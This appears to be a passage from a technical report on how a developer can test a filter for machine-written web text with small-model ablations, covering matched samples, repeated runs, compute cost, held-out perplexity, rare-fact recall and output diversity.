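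The developer then trains small models from scratch. *TBDFiltering* (2026) is a useful example of the basic design. It trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens, chosen either by a quality filter or at random from the same web collections, and the filtered data gave better results on eight tests. For a screen against machine text, a reasonable set of comparisons is:

- A random sample of the unfiltered collection.
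- A sample of the same size with flagged pages removed.
- A sample of the same size with an equal number of unflagged pages removed, matched to the flagged ones by topic, length and type of site.
- A sample of the same size with flagged pages down-weighted.

The matched sample is needed because removing flagged pages also changes the mix of subjects. If the filter mostly removes small-business pages, test scores might rise for that reason alone. Training each version three times with different random starting points shows how much scores vary by chance.

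Filtering leaves less text to train on, and comparing samples of equal size doesn't show the effect of that loss. The developer should therefore also compare models trained on everything each policy leaves, repeating the smaller sets so that each model uses the same amount of computing. Model size also matters, since in Mohri and colleagues' tests the smallest model did better with most of the filters, while larger ones eventually did better without any. If a filter's advantage shrinks as the test models grow, it may reverse in the full-size model.

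These runs need far less computing than the final one. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so twelve runs of a 330-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens would need about 0.1% of the computing used to train a 7-billion-parameter model on as many tokens as Olmo 3 was trained on.

Besides average test scores, the developer can compare the models' perplexity on human text written before 2022 and kept out of training. This is a better measure than training loss, which is misleading because machine text is easy to predict. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, training loss kept falling as the share of synthetic data rose, even as the model got worse.

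To test recall of rare facts, the developer can write questions about facts that appear on only one or two pages of the unfiltered collection. A small model may know too few of these facts to show a difference, so the developer can also insert several hundred invented facts before screening, each at a known frequency. If two models each answer about 30% of 1,000 questions correctly, a gap of less than four percentage points between them could easily be due to chance. It is also worth comparing several filter strengths, because SynthSentry's filter reduced recall only once it had removed most of the collection.

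To compare diversity, the developer should have every model answer the same prompts at the same length, then measure vocabulary, the number of distinct three-word sequences and repetition. Breaking the results down by language and subject would show whether the filter removes the prose of second-language writers or a whole field of research.

Suppose the filter raises the average score by 0.3 points, but scores from repeated runs differ by 0.4 points and recall of rare facts falls by six points. The filter probably caused the drop in recall, while the gain in average score is small enough to be chance. The developer could then raise the detector's threshold, restore flagged pages that contain facts found nowhere else, or delete only pages with a second warning sign, before running the comparison again.
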